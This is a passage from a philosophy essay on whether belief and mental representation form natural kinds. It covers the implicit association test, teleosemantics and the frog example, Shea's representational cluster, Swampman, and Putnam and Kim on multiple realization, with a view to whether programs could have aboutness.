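There may also be positive evidence against a single kind. *The Belief Illusion* (Jenson 2015) recommends dropping belief from cognitive science, though not from everyday talk. Its argument draws on how scientists became convinced that molecules exist. In 1913 Jean Perrin listed thirteen ways of measuring Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of any substance. They relied on phenomena as different as the jiggling of particles in a liquid and radioactive decay, yet all gave practically the same result, which would have been an astonishing coincidence if there were no molecules. Jenson calls something *fragile* when independent and apparently reliable ways of detecting it disagree wildly and nobody can explain the disagreement away. Phlogiston was fragile because burnt wood left ashes lighter than the wood, as if something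 had escaped, but metals gained weight when they burned.

We detect beliefs mainly through what people say and what they do. In a study by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, people looked at four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which they liked best. They consistently chose the pair on the far right and explained their choice by its colour or texture, although all four pairs were identical. Jenson reads their explanations as evidence that they believed the stockings differed, and their tendency to pick by position as evidence that they didn't believe this.

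Jenson relies most on the implicit association test. Participants first say, anonymously, whether they prefer European Americans, prefer African Americans, or like both equally. Then they sort faces and words as fast as they can with two keys. In one round, they press one key for European American faces and good words such as "joy", and the other for African American faces and bad words such as "failure". Another round reverses the pairings, and most people sort more slowly. Kristin Lane and colleagues (2007), whose review Jenson quotes, found an average preference for white people of 0.80 standard deviations on the sorting tasks and 0.31 in people's stated preferences.

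These numbers are weaker evidence than Jenson needs, because on average both measures point in the same direction and differ only in size. The many individuals who say they like both groups equally but still sort more slowly when the pairings change are better evidence. But an association between a face and the word "failure" isn't a belief, because it has no content that could be true or false. Jenson answers that people with racist attitudes usually have them because of racist beliefs, so the test detects beliefs indirectly. This is the weakest step in the argument, because someone could pick up the association from films without accepting any claim about anybody.

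According to *Troubles with the Natural-Kind Approach*, Jenson's argument requires belief to have both features that critics demand: a single state behind speech and action, and rough consistency. Jenson thinks that everyday psychology assumes consistency, and cites an experiment by Joanna Korman and Bertram Malle. They gave people odd sentences, such as one about an accountant who put his books in order because he wanted the ice cream truck to pass, and asked them to add details that would make the sentences make sense. People most often added beliefs and desires that made the action reasonable.

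If no inner state has both features, we need something to replace belief. Jenson imagines Sarah, a professor and civil rights activist who has argued in print that races are not biologically real. As an admissions officer, she rejects a disproportionate number of applicants with names typical of African Americans. Saying that she both believes and doesn't believe that the groups are intellectually equal explains very little. Jenson suggests attributing two kinds of state to her instead, a control representation that guides what she says and writes, and an automatic representation that takes over when she is tired. This would at least predict that her decisions get worse late in the day.

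Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum would keep the word "belief" but drop the requirement that a person's beliefs be consistent. Their 2018 paper defends the view that beliefs are stored in separate fragments. It was a reply to a related argument by Schwitzgebel, but it also fits Jenson's cases. Sarah would have one belief in the fragment she uses for writing articles and a conflicting one in the fragment she uses for reading applications. Some independent findings support this view. Mandelbaum and Nicolas Porot describe evidence that people automatically accept whatever they hear or read, and that rejecting it takes effort, which distraction can disrupt. Keeping a large body of beliefs consistent also seems to require more computation than any brain could carry out.

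Both sides therefore accept that Sarah has two conflicting inner states but disagree about whether the states are of the same kind. Jenson thinks they aren't, because the automatic state may affect her actions without passing through practical reasoning, where beliefs and desires are supposed to interact.

Jenson also cites a study in which Lee Ross and colleagues (1975) gave people real and fake suicide notes and asked them to pick out the real ones. They told some participants, chosen at random, that they had got 24 out of 25 right, and told others that they had got only 10. Afterwards they told everyone that these scores were bogus. The people with the high scores still thought that they had done better than others and would do better in future.

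Jenson uses this result against Tamar Gendler, who reserves "belief" for states that respond to evidence and calls the automatic ones "aliefs". If ordinary beliefs can survive the loss of all their evidence, and if, as another study found, training can weaken automatic biases, then responsiveness to evidence doesn't separate beliefs from aliefs. But this also weakens Jenson's case for two kinds, because it removes one difference between them. The result also fits the claim that people accept things automatically and reject them only with effort. If that claim holds for beliefs in general, it looks like the sort of surprising generalisation that Posłajko says is missing.

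### What could hold the cluster together

Zawidzki thinks that the generalisations are already familiar. A detective who tricks a suspect into giving himself away has to keep track of what the suspect knows, and it is hard to see how this could work so often if nothing followed from having a belief. Boyd's account also requires a mechanism, and Zawidzki offers two that don't depend on finding beliefs in the brain.

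Natural selection is one explanation of why we can predict behavior by attributing beliefs and desires. Dennett argued that selection tends to produce well-designed creatures, so we can predict what such a creature will do by assuming it will act rationally given its beliefs and desires. Nothing inside the creature has to correspond to each belief, just as a bird's wing can conform to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them. We predict a chess program in the same way, and its programmers' work explains why we succeed. Zawidzki admits that selection doesn't always find the best design. Dennett also accepted that two quite different sets of beliefs might fit the same creature equally well, with no deeper fact to decide between them. This is a problem for anyone who wants to know what a particular state is about.

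The other mechanism is social, and Zawidzki takes it from Robert Brandom. Someone who says that Cleveland is north of Columbus is committed to Columbus being south of Cleveland, and other people will hold them to it. Believing something is then a specific social role, and the pressure to live up to it keeps believers predictable. This explains why, if a friend says that a team will lose and then bets on it to win, we can demand an explanation or tell them to change the bet, instead of concluding that we were wrong about what they believe.

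Posłajko replies that the role is too thin to predict much. He borrows an example from Crispin Wright, in which someone who believes that the sea is cold may refuse to bathe, or may plunge in because they like cold water or want to show fortitude. People also have weak wills and strange background assumptions, and we still say they have the belief. The role may require little more than saying that the sea is cold, or nodding when someone else does. As for the detective, our success with other people may come from processes that we aren't aware of and that don't use the concept of belief. Annemarie Kalis's paper describes communities that get along well without explaining actions by inner causes.

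The point about the cold sea isn't decisive, because predictions from a kind usually need further facts. Knowing that a lump of metal is gold, for example, doesn't tell us whether it will melt unless we also know how hot the furnace is. The question is how well we can predict what swimmers will do once we know what they want as well as what they believe. Posłajko's reply also does little to weaken the appeal to natural selection, because that appeal doesn't depend on social roles.

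In the same issue of Studia Semiotyczne, Devin Sanchez Curry also defends a socially constituted kind, but looks for it in the people who attribute beliefs. Suppose Alicja says that Jan and Lena think Poland will qualify for the World Cup. Curry agrees with Posłajko that Jan and Lena may have no deep inner similarity. But both fit Alicja's model of someone with that belief, and the model helps her predict their bets, plans and disappointment. Posłajko had already objected to a view like this, arguing that attributing something can have effects even if the thing isn't real. Accusations of witchcraft got women killed, although there were no witches. Curry thinks the cases differ because the accusations were false, whereas Alicja is right about Jan and Lena. Posłajko answers that an attribution can be true without supporting predictions, as when we call someone a head of state.

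Even if Curry is right, this sort of kind wouldn't support the argument about machines. Curry holds that Jan and Lena's beliefs are about Poland because Alicja represents them that way. Original intentionality was supposed to be independent of anyone's interpretation, so on this view Jan and Lena don't have it, and a program that fitted Alicja's model would have as good a claim to beliefs about Poland as they do. We would also need to know why Alicja's own representation is about Poland.

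### Reasoning without content

Piotr Kozak uses rationality to argue that beliefs are causes with stable content. Students who believe that 3 is greater than 2 and that 2 is greater than 1, but also that 3 is less than 1, ought to change their minds, and sometimes they do. Kozak starts from Wilhelm Wundt's idea that a rule can bind people only if the facts about them allow them to follow it. A law requiring everyone to move faster than light would bind nobody. If rules of reasoning sometimes change how we reason, something must connect them to our behaviour, and Kozak says that only beliefs can do this. For example, we accept that if p then q and that q is false, and as a result we come to accept that p is false. Unless there are supernatural gaps in this process, these attitudes must be causes. They must also keep the same content from one occasion to the next, or nobody could tell whether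 a person was following the rule.

Kozak answers the objection that people are bad at logic by saying that a few people do solve Peter Wason's selection task, and the argument needs only a few. In the task, people see four cards, each with a number on one side and a colour on the other. In Kozak's version, the visible sides show 3, 8, blue and red, and people must say which cards to turn over to check whether every card with an even number is blue on the back. The answer is the 8 and the red card, and fewer than one in ten people in the original study got it right.

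According to Posłajko, we can judge people by a norm without supposing that they ever decided to follow it. We correct each other's English, for example, though hardly anyone has decided to obey its rules. He thinks that people pick up ways of reasoning unconsciously, that others criticise them, and that further unconscious processes sometimes bring improvement. This account denies that anyone can intentionally adopt a norm of reasoning, which he admits may be a serious drawback.

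Horowitz's view suggests a less demanding way to resist Kozak. Horowitz thinks that people do have inner states that cause behaviour and that everyday psychology tracks, but that these states have logical and syntactic structure and no content. A state with the structure "if p then q" and another with the structure "not q" can together produce one with the structure "not p", whatever p and q might be about, so the structure is enough to explain the reasoning. Horowitz also appeals to the principle from the philosophy of science that a theory's success supports only those parts of it that do the explaining. The predictive success of everyday psychology is then evidence that people have structured inner states, but not that those states are about anything.

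Posłajko agrees that inner states cause behaviour and that they might have a syntax, which is for scientists to discover. But he thinks it would take something like a pre-established harmony for that syntax to match the sentences we use to report beliefs, and extraordinary evidence to show that it did. If Horowitz is right despite this objection, Marie and a program could have inner states of exactly the same kind without either of them thinking about Paris, because Horowitz holds that nothing concrete ever has intentional properties. So finding a single kind beneath the human cases would not by itself show that its members have content.

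### How strict should the standard be?

Most of these replies assume that belief would be real if it passed a suitable test for natural kinds. Hensel argues in *Troubles with the Natural-Kind Approach* that no available test is suitable. On strict accounts, natural kinds have sharp boundaries, have properties explained by lower-level kinds, and fit into a single hierarchy. Belief would then need an exact boundary with supposition, and there would always have to be a fact about whether someone believes that Marty loves cheesecake or only that he likes it. But respectable scientific categories fail these tests too. Water and tigers have blurred edges, physics alone can't explain all the chemical behaviour of molecules, chemists have more than one concept of an acid, and biologists use over twenty concepts of a species.

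More lenient accounts, like Boyd's and Khalidi's, fit scientific practice better and might well include belief. But they rely mainly on successful predictions, and people who think kinds are conventional don't deny that the predictions succeed. Boyd himself once called natural kinds "social constructions" suited to the projects of particular disciplines. Hensel's best example is the choleric personality, which Posłajko had offered as an obviously arbitrary category. It belonged to a theory of bodily humours that dominated medicine from roughly the second century to the seventeenth, and it yielded many useful predictions by the standards of the time. Argon, by contrast, hardly reacts with anything, so there may be less to predict about it.

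This dilemma is a bigger problem for realists than for Posłajko, because passing a lenient test wouldn't show that belief is real, while failing one would still count against it. The dilemma also affects the argument about machines, which works only if Marie's state and the program's are of the same kind regardless of anyone's purposes. If kinds depend partly on a discipline's projects, a psychologist who studies how children learn might group the two states together while a psychiatrist separates them, and neither would be mistaken.

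Corns (2023), in *Promiscuous Kinds and Individual Minds*, offers a way to keep everyday mental kinds without expecting science to adopt them. Corns defines a promiscuous kind as one that works better than any alternative for some explanations and predictions, none of which are scientific. Pain is the main example. Each pain results from its own mixture of genetic, chemical, biological, psychological and social mechanisms, none of which is specific to pain. Scientists therefore do better to talk about the mechanisms, but in everyday life we have no better explanation than "her back hurts" for why a friend has cancelled dinner. Corns concludes that pain is real but not a natural kind. Posłajko would not call it real, but otherwise the two positions are close.

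Corns suspects that many everyday mental kinds are like this. We developed our everyday understanding of minds to deal with particular people, and people are idiosyncratic. For many beliefs, it may never be useful for any science to generalise about everyone who holds them, though it can be useful to Marie's sister to know what Marie believes. Jenson, who wants to remove belief from science, makes a similar point about trees. No biological group contains all trees and nothing else, but gardeners have no reason to stop using the word. If belief is a promiscuous kind, no discovery about Marie's brain will tell us whether a program has beliefs. We would have to find out whether treating the program as a believer explains and predicts its behaviour better than any other description, which is roughly how Schwitzgebel expects people to decide about robots.

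## What cognitive science offers as the kind: information, function and structure

Intentionality could be a natural kind even if belief is not. Psychologists and neuroscientists explain much behaviour by representations that few people would call beliefs, such as the states that let someone walk down a busy street without bumping into people. If these states share a nature, premise 2 may be true of "about" and false of "belief". Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) gives a detailed account of what that nature might be, but it leaves out beliefs, desires and conscious states, whose content Shea thinks may need a different theory.

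Philosophers had already tried to explain content by information, by function and by structure, and they often used the frog as a test case. When something small and dark moves across a frog's field of view, certain cells in its visual system fire, a response labelled R here, and the frog snaps. The moving thing is usually a fly, which is food for the frog. Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, lists three things that R might represent, each of which has a defender: *fly*, *frog food* and *small dark moving thing*. The choice determines when the frog is mistaken. When the frog snaps at a rolling black bead, R is wrong if it means *fly* or *frog food*, but right if it means *small dark moving thing*. When the frog snaps at an edible beetle, R is wrong only if it means *fly*.

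### Information

A state carries correlational information about a condition if the state's occurrence changes the probability of the condition. So R carries information about food if

P(food | R) ≠ P(food),

where the left side is the probability that there is food in front of the frog, given that R is firing. Suppose there is food within reach at one moment in a hundred, but at eighty in a hundred of the moments when R fires. Then R raises the probability of food from 0.01 to 0.8, and a frog that snaps when R fires will eat better than one that snaps at random.

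Shea adds that an animal can rely on a correlation only where it holds for a single underlying reason. In his example, a certain shade of green is a sign of harmful bacteria in meat and happens also to be a sign of a toxin in leaves. Someone who fell ill after eating green meat and then avoided green leaves would be right by luck, because the two correlations are unrelated.

R carries information about too many things for information alone to determine what it represents. R raises the probability of food, of flies, of small dark moving things and of a certain pattern of light on the frog's retina. A state usually correlates best with its nearest causes, so if R were about whatever it correlates with most strongly, the frog would represent only events in its own eyes and nerves. A weak correlation can also be the important one, since an animal may do well to run from a faint sign of a predator.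 An either/or condition is always at least as probable as each of its parts, as a bird overhead is more likely to be an eagle or a crow than to be an eagle. If R means *food or bead*, the frog that snaps at the bead has made no mistake, and by adding enough alternatives we could make R correct every time. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

Fred Dretske's definition of information was stricter. He held that a state carries the information that a condition obtains only if P(condition | state) = 1 (Rupert 2018, *Representation and mental representation*). Suppose a barn worker has an inner state that cows, and sometimes horses, set off. The state then carries only the information that there is a cow or a horse, which can't be false. Dretske used learning to explain how error is possible. If the state leads the worker to fetch a milking stool, and fetching the stool has been useful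 only when the animal was a cow, then cows explain why the state came to control that behaviour. The state has acquired the function of indicating cows, so it misrepresents when a horse sets it off.

### Function

Dretske's theory already combines information with function, because a state can fail to perform its function. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood. Ruth Millikan gave teleosemantics, the family of theories that explain content by function, its first full formulation in a 1984 book, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Mental Representation*. For Millikan, these functions come from natural selection. A trait's function is whatever its earlier instances did that helped their owners survive and reproduce, even if the trait rarely does it. Hardly any sperm fertilise an egg, for example, but fertilising eggs is still their function.

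Millikan starts from the part of a system that uses a representation, which she calls its consumer. A representation's content is the condition that explains why the consumer's response to it succeeded in the past. Shea illustrates this with honeybees. A returning bee that waggles vertically for two seconds might send other bees 400 metres towards the sun. In the past, such flights helped the hive because there was nectar at the end of them. So the dance means that there is nectar 400 metres away towards the sun, and if the nectar has gone, the dance is wrong.

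On this theory R means *frog food*, because snapping helped ancestral frogs only when they caught something nutritious. Karen Neander also explains content by function, but her work on toads, as Egan describes it, leads to a different conclusion. Certain cells in the toad's optic tectum, a visual area of the midbrain, fire at moving worm-like shapes whether or not they are edible, and don't fire at food that doesn't look and move that way. Neander concludes that the cells represent *moving wormlike stimulus at location x*. A toad that snaps at a worm-shaped piece of card has then seen it correctly, even though it gets no food. So appealing to function explains how a snap can be an error but doesn't settle which snaps are errors.

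Shea sees two further problems for Millikan. First, consumers are hard to find in a brain, where connections run forwards, backwards and sideways, and often no single part takes in a set of representations and produces behaviour. Second, most of the representations psychologists study are learned. Evolution may have given us a general ability to pick out patterns in sound, and someone may use it to learn the song of a loon. That ability's evolutionary function doesn't determine whether the representation they form is about loons, one particular loon or a pattern of sound waves.

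### Structure

A subway map is useful because the lines between its dots match the tracks between the stations. More exactly, there is a mapping f from dots to stations such that, for any dots a and b,

if a line joins a and b, then a track joins f(a) and f(b).

Mathematicians call a mapping that preserves relations in this way a homomorphism.

Rats seem to have something similar. Each place cell in a rat's hippocampus tends to fire when the rat is in a particular place, so f can map each cell to its place. Cells that tend to be active together correspond to places that are close together, and the rat uses this to work out routes. Morgan and Piccinini (2017), in *Towards a Cognitive Neuroscience of Intentionality*, describe a model by Alexei Samsonovich and Bruce McNaughton. In the model, signals about the distance and direction the rat has moved push a "bump" of activity across a network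 of place cells, so that the position of the bump tracks the position of the rat. If the bump is in the wrong position, the rat will set off in the wrong direction and miss its food.

However, correspondences are easy to find. Suppose places A, B and C lie in a row, so that B is next to both A and C. Three coins in a stack have the same structure, since the middle coin touches the other two. Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday have it too. Nobody would say the coins are about the places. Preserving nearness also doesn't show which cell stands for which place. If we swap which cells stand for A and C, neighbours still map to neighbours, but a rat that relied on the swapped mapping would go to the wrong end of the row.

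Structure helps only a little in the frog's case. If neighbouring cells in its visual system respond to neighbouring parts of the scene, their layout might explain how the tongue goes to the right spot. But the fly, the food and the small dark thing are all in that spot, so the layout doesn't settle which of them the frog represents.

The psychologist Randy Gallistel therefore adds two conditions to homomorphism. On his account, A represents B only if information flowing from B produces the match between them, and if using A helps the system deal with B. With these additions, the structural theory includes information and something much like function. Alex Morgan has argued that the information theory also includes structure, since whenever one system carries information about another, there is some homomorphism between them. This holds even for a car's oil light, whose two states correspond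 to enough oil and too little.

### Shea's cluster

Shea combines the ingredients. His simplest example is an imaginary cart that moves along a track and recharges its battery at a point T. One internal register, r, varies with the cart's position. Another, t, has a fixed level that corresponds to T. The cart computes

δ = t − r

and the result drives the wheels, which stop when δ is zero. Say that T is at 10 and the cart is at 4. Then δ is 6, and the cart rolls forwards. If someone shoves it to 13, δ is −3, and it rolls back. Now suppose that dirt on a sensor makes r too high by 2. The cart will stop at 8, where r reads 10, and its battery will run down. We can explain this failure by saying that r misrepresented where the cart was.

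For Shea, talk of content is appropriate here because three things occur together:

- The system reaches an outcome *robustly*, from different starting points and in different conditions.
- Something has *stabilised* the outcome. Reaching it in the past helps to explain why the system still does so, through natural selection, learning from feedback or the survival of the individual.
- The system reaches the outcome by *internal processing* of states that correlate with the relevant parts of the world or share their structure. Subtracting r from t is a sensible way to get to T only because r and t correspond to positions.

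Deliberate design can take the place of stabilisation, but Shea doesn't use it to explain original intentionality, because what something was designed to do depends on the designer's own thoughts.

These features go together in animals for a reason. A mountain chickadee can find food it has hidden, from many directions and in many conditions. Finding food has kept the bird alive and rewarded its learning, and it helped its ancestors to breed. Selection and learning tend to make useful outcomes more robust, and processing information about the surroundings is a good way to do that. This looks like one of Boyd's clusters, in which a mechanism keeps the properties together. Shea says it is a natural kind on one reading of Boyd's theory, although, unlike Boyd, he requires every member to have all three core features. He also thinks the cluster supports many inductions, for instance about how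 a system will weigh different sources of information. Posłajko could find no generalisations of this sort about belief.

The cluster excludes some things that a looser theory would let in. Saying that a rifle's firing pin represents that someone has pulled the trigger adds nothing to the explanation that each part pushes the next. Shea says the same about certain bacteria that contain tiny magnets, which line the bacterium up with the Earth's magnetic field so that it swims along it. Other philosophers have argued at length about whether the magnets represent north or water without oxygen.

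It is less clear that Shea has found *one* kind. His theory allows two relations to the world (correlation and structural correspondence) and four sources of function (selection, learning, survival and design), which gives eight sufficient conditions for content. Shea accepts this and doesn't claim that a single theory lies behind them. In all the natural sources of function (all except design), an outcome becomes more likely because of what it led to before, which is a reason to treat them as varieties of one kind. Correlation and structural correspondence have no similar link, unless Morgan is right that they are much the same.

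### Is the content a gloss?

Shea's theory implies that the frog's R represents nutritious flying objects. R's correlation with food directly explains how the frog feeds itself. R's correlation with small dark things explains this only if we add that small dark things are usually food, and Shea holds that only the direct, or "unmediated", explanation fixes content.

Egan objects that all these correlations are equally objective and that the frog exploits all of them. One explanation seems more direct only because we have already described the frog's task as getting food. A preference for shorter explanations is a fact about theorists, so it can't determine what a frog's brain represents. Shea holds that explanatory relations are objective and that other sciences rely on them too.

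There does seem to be a real difference between the correlations. In a pond full of beads, frogs would go hungry however well R tracked small dark things. If R tracked food by smell, say, they would eat well even if none of the food was dark. So the correlation with food is the important one for a frog that needs to eat. Egan could answer that frogs also reliably catch small dark things, and that doing so helped keep their ancestors alive too. Shea would say that it helped less directly than getting food did, just as a monkey's arm movement helps less directly than getting the grape. But this assumes that one contribution can be more direct than another, which Egan disputes. Shea explains well why R has a certain content *given* a task, but explains less well why the frog has that task and not a narrower one.

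Egan accepts that representations are real inner structures that explain what the animal does, but treats their content as a "gloss", a convenient way of summarising what a structure correlates with in normal conditions. Shea replies that anyone who accepts the cluster and its role in explaining success and failure has accepted everything that matters, and is only objecting to a label. The disagreement is more than verbal where machines are concerned. If researchers found the same kind of structure in a rat and in a program, Shea's view would imply that both structures had original aboutness, while Egan's would imply that they belonged to a real kind but that what they were about still depended partly on the researchers' interests.

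### Swampman

Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, produces a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a person. Suppose the person is Marie, and the duplicate picks up a pen and writes "Paris is in France". On Millikan's theory, nothing in the duplicate is about Paris or anything else, because its parts lack the evolutionary history that would give them functions.

Many people find this absurd. Shea puts little weight on that reaction but thinks the case raises a good question. A psychologist's predictions about Marie would work just as well for the duplicate, so the two seem to share some present property that supports those predictions. Millikan answers that what we learn about some humans carries over to others because humans have a common ancestry, and the duplicate is outside that historical kind. That may be so, but a wider kind based on present structure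 could still include both humans and the duplicate.

A kind can depend on history and still have physical states as members. Sunburn is a physical state of the skin, but an identical burn caused by a hot lamp would not be sunburn, so someone who examined only the skin could not always tell whether it was sunburnt. Similarly, if content depends on history, a complete description of a brain at one moment would not show what its states were about, or whether they were about anything.

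It is harder to see how such a kind could explain behaviour, since Marie's past doesn't move the pen. Dretske answered that history explains why a state leads to one kind of action and not another. The cow-state in the barn triggers the trip to the milking stool by its physical properties alone, but the person's past with cows explains why it leads to the stool and not to a saddle. Only luck explains why the duplicate's states lead to the same actions as Marie's.

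Shea's theory needs much less history. He imagines two monkeys that, like Swampman, were created by lightning. One reaches for the grapes it sees, and the other always reaches 15 degrees to the right of them. Shea says that when they first appear, neither gets anything right or wrong, because nothing yet makes one result a success and the other a failure. The first monkey begins to have states with content once reaching for grapes has fed it and rewarded its learning, while the second monkey's habit has done nothing for it. Shea admits that a new duplicate has no such states, but this is easier to accept than the older view that it would never have any, however long it lived and learned. Egan, who rejects much of Shea's theory, welcomes this part of it.

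### One word, several notions

Robert Cummins thinks it naive to ask what mental representation is without saying which theory the question is about. In his view, we should first find out what representations explain in a particular theory, and then ask what they would have to be to explain it. Stich reports that Cummins applies this method to "orthodox" computational theories, which treat thinking as the manipulation of symbols, and concludes that two systems with the same physical make-up have the same representations in this sense, whatever their history or surroundings. Marie's duplicate would then have all of Marie's representations from the start, whereas on Millikan's theory the duplicate has none.

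Stich thinks there are many things to explain about the mind, at many levels, so several accounts of representation could be correct at once. This possibility threatens premise 2 more than the argument over the frog does, because it doesn't require anyone to be mistaken. Although two theories can describe one kind differently, as Stich pointed out about belief, these theories have conflicting implications for the same case even given all the same physical and historical facts, so they are about different kinds unless one of them is wrong.

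Ramsey (2007), in *Demands on a representational theory*, argues that many of the states that scientists call representations don't represent anything. He compares the continued use of the term to astronomers' belief in solid spheres, which explained how the stars kept their positions when people thought that the stars circled the Earth every day. Copernicus proposed that the Earth turns instead, which made the spheres unnecessary, but astronomers went on believing in them for decades. Ramsey thinks that representations helped explain cognition in the older symbol-based theories, and that researchers kept using the word in theories of neural networks, where it mostly doesn't belong. If someone called viruses "representations", it would be true that these representations cause disease, but the idea of representing would add nothing to the explanation.

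Ramsey contrasts maps and models, which can stand in for something, with "receptors", which only react to it, as the sensor in an automatic tap reacts to a hand. The frog's R looks a lot like a receptor. Morgan and Piccinini reply that neuroscientists also posit plenty of maps and models, such as the network of place cells and a proposed network in the brainstem that helps keep the eyes still. The brainstem network's stable states correspond to the possible positions of the eye, and its current state serves as a memory of where the eye is pointing. This is a good answer to the claim that modern neuroscience makes little use of maps.

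Morgan and Piccinini also use Morgan's argument about homomorphism to deny any real difference between receptors and maps. This reply is less helpful because it makes an oil light a structural representation, and Ramsey's complaint was that "representation" had come to mean little more than an inner state that causes something. But Ramsey's own test has a weakness too, because it relies on our ordinary standards to decide whether a state's role is recognisably that of a representation. Those standards may be a poor guide if the kind is one that nobody has yet described.

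For *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (2023), Luis Favela and Edouard Machery surveyed 736 psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers. They described scenarios in which a brain responds to a stimulus, and tested whether people would apply the word "representation" or any of five other descriptions, such as "carries information". The disciplines differed little. Respondents were unsure which brain activity involved representations, and they preferred plain causal descriptions. Premise 1 doesn't require experts to know what representation *is*, just as people in 1750 could agree on which glasses contained water without knowing what water was. But if experts are unsure which states are samples of representation, it is harder for the word to pick out a kind through its samples.

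### A mental kind still to find

Morgan and Piccinini argue that even if the sceptics are wrong and a single kind combines information, function and structure, it would not be what Brentano was interested in, because plants have it. A plant's internal clock has states that correspond to stages of the day, light keeps it in step with the day, and the plant uses it to turn its leaves towards the sun. By Gallistel's definition, the clock represents the time of day. Morgan and Piccinini accept this, but they don't think the plant has a mind.

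Morgan and Piccinini compare explaining intentionality to explaining life. Biologists explained life by finding the mechanisms that give living things their special abilities, not by widening the word "alive" to cover rocks. Similarly, researchers would have to explain intentionality by finding the particular representations that give minds their special abilities, such as thinking about things that don't exist. Because centaurs don't exist, neurons whose function was to track them would never have performed that function. Perhaps the brain instead represents a centaur by combining representations of two real things, a man's head and torso and a horse's body. Morgan and Piccinini call this sketch simplistic and say that more work is needed to identify a distinctively mental kind of representation. Lycan had said much the same of "belief".

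Rupert proposes that a representation is mental if it meets three conditions. It must belong to a system whose parts together explain intelligent behaviour, help to guide behaviour towards what it represents, and depend on distinctively cognitive processing. One of Rupert's examples of such processing is backpropagation, which trains artificial networks by passing their errors backwards through them. A plant's clock would presumably fail, since people don't usually count turning towards the sun as intelligent behaviour. But the proposal then needs an independent account of intelligence, or it will only separate minds from plants by assuming that we can already tell them apart. Schlicht (2018), in *Does Separating Intentionality From Mental Representation Imply Radical Enactivism?*, suggests that representation belongs to mechanisms inside an agent, whereas intentionality belongs to the agent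 as a whole, and that a simple creature could be directed at something without representing it. If so, scientists could identify the kind that representations belong to without identifying intentionality.

Angela Mendelovici and David Bourget argued in a 2023 paper that philosophers had not made much progress in explaining intentionality in scientific terms. Piccinini disagrees in *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality*, citing, among other things, work on neural representations as structures that simulate what they represent, and on how brains recombine these structures to represent what is false or doesn't exist. Piccinini thinks much intentionality is unconscious, so it makes sense to start with that and bring in consciousness later.

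Replying in the comments below Piccinini's post, Mendelovici distinguishes "easy" problems, such as saying what brain scientists mean by representation, from the "hard" problem of explaining what we notice when we think that 2 + 2 = 4 or see a blue cup. She and Bourget want theorists to show that information, function and the rest are enough to produce what we notice in such cases. Piccinini doesn't see this as a separate task, because whatever explains intentionality must be enough for it. Mendelovici agrees but points out that this doesn't show anybody has explained intentionality.

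She seems to be right about the logic. A complete account of the frog's R would leave open whether Marie's conscious thought of Paris is about Paris in the same way. Piccinini has some evidence that it is, since conscious and unconscious states can both be about things that are false or don't exist. Mendelovici and Bourget reply that abstract features like these can occur without intentionality. Mendelovici ends by suggesting, in terms both sides might accept, that there is a "representation-like thing" in conscious states and another in unconscious ones, and that showing they are the same would take an argument. Premise 2 needs that argument if its samples are to include both Marie's thought and the frog's R.

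## Can one kind have both living and manufactured members?

Elements made in laboratories can belong to natural kinds, but premise 3 makes the harder claim that Marie's belief about Paris belongs to a kind that does not require living tissue. Cognitive scientists try to explain representation in terms of correlation, function and structure, which all seem to occur outside living things. But perhaps these produce aboutness only in brains, and nobody has noticed this condition because all the clear samples come from brains.

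### The octopus and the cheque

In the 1950s, several philosophers proposed that each type of mental state is a type of brain state. In *The Nature of Mental States* (1967), Putnam questioned whether this could be true of pain. In a passage quoted in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (Kim, 1992), he argued that anyone who says pain is a brain state has to find a physical-chemical state that can occur in the brain of a mammal, a reptile and a mollusc, but never in a creature that can't feel pain. (Octopuses are molluscs, and Putnam had no doubt that they feel pain.) He thought it far more likely that different brains produce pain in different ways. Philosophers call this multiple realization. The physical state underlying a higher-level state "realizes" it, and can differ from one system to another.

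Block and Fodor (1972), in *What Psychological States Are Not*, gave three reasons to think that the same psychological state can have different physical bases. After an early brain injury, the right hemisphere of a right-handed person can take over language, so different parts of the brain can serve the same psychological function. Different lineages often evolve different solutions to the same problem, so human pain may have little physiology in common with pain in distantly related animals. And if psychological words can apply to artifacts, someone could probably build a machine that resembled a person psychologically but lacked the corresponding brain states.

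Only the last of these reasons concerns machines, and its premise is that a machine could have mental states. The other two show at most that a mental state does not require one particular arrangement of neurons. An injured brain and an octopus's brain both consist of living cells, so they could share whatever living cells contribute to mental states.

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, gave a more general reason to expect kinds whose members are made of different materials. The special sciences are the sciences other than basic physics, such as economics. If Gresham's law, which says that bad money drives out good, is true, it applies to payments made with strings of wampum, dollar bills or signed cheques. Each payment is a physical event, but a physical description that covered them all would be a long list of unlike things.

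The same may hold in psychology. Suppose that mental states of type M1 bring about states of type M2. To reduce this law to physics in the traditional sense, we would need physical kinds P1 and P2 such that, as a matter of natural law,

M1 ↔ P1, M2 ↔ P2 and P1 → P2.

The double arrows mean that the mental state occurs exactly when the physical one does. Fodor granted that physics might contain a kind that matched monetary exchange, but thought this would be "an accident on a cosmic scale". He thought a match between psychological and neurological kinds was no more likely, partly because automata might one day fit psychological descriptions without fitting any neurological ones.

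### Two minerals called jade

Kim accepts multiple realization for the sake of argument and draws nearly the opposite conclusion from it. His example is jade, which turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. Suppose people had examined millions of pieces of jade, found them all green, and later learned that every piece was jadeite. They would have excellent evidence that jadeite is green but none about nephrite, so "Jade is green" would not be the well-confirmed law it had seemed to be. Jade is not projectible, because what we find in samples of one mineral gives us no evidence about the other.

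Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, gives a medical version of the point. Suppose ibuprofen has helped 50,000 people with arthritis. Each of them is also a person with arthritis or lupus. If these cases confirmed that ibuprofen helps everyone with arthritis or lupus, they would also confirm that it helps people with lupus, even though nobody has tested it on them. Kim doesn't object to "or" as such. Every emerald is either African or not African, but emeralds from different continents are alike in the ways that matter, so findings about some of them apply to the rest.

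Now suppose that pain has three possible realizers: Nh in humans, Nr in reptiles and Nm in Martians. The laws of nature then ensure that a creature is in pain exactly when it is in the state

N = Nh or Nr or Nm.

Kim presents defenders of multiple realization with a dilemma:

1. If N is a kind, pain matches a physical kind after all, and the argument against reducing psychology fails.
2. If N is too mixed to be a kind, then pain isn't a kind either, because pain and N occur in exactly the same cases.

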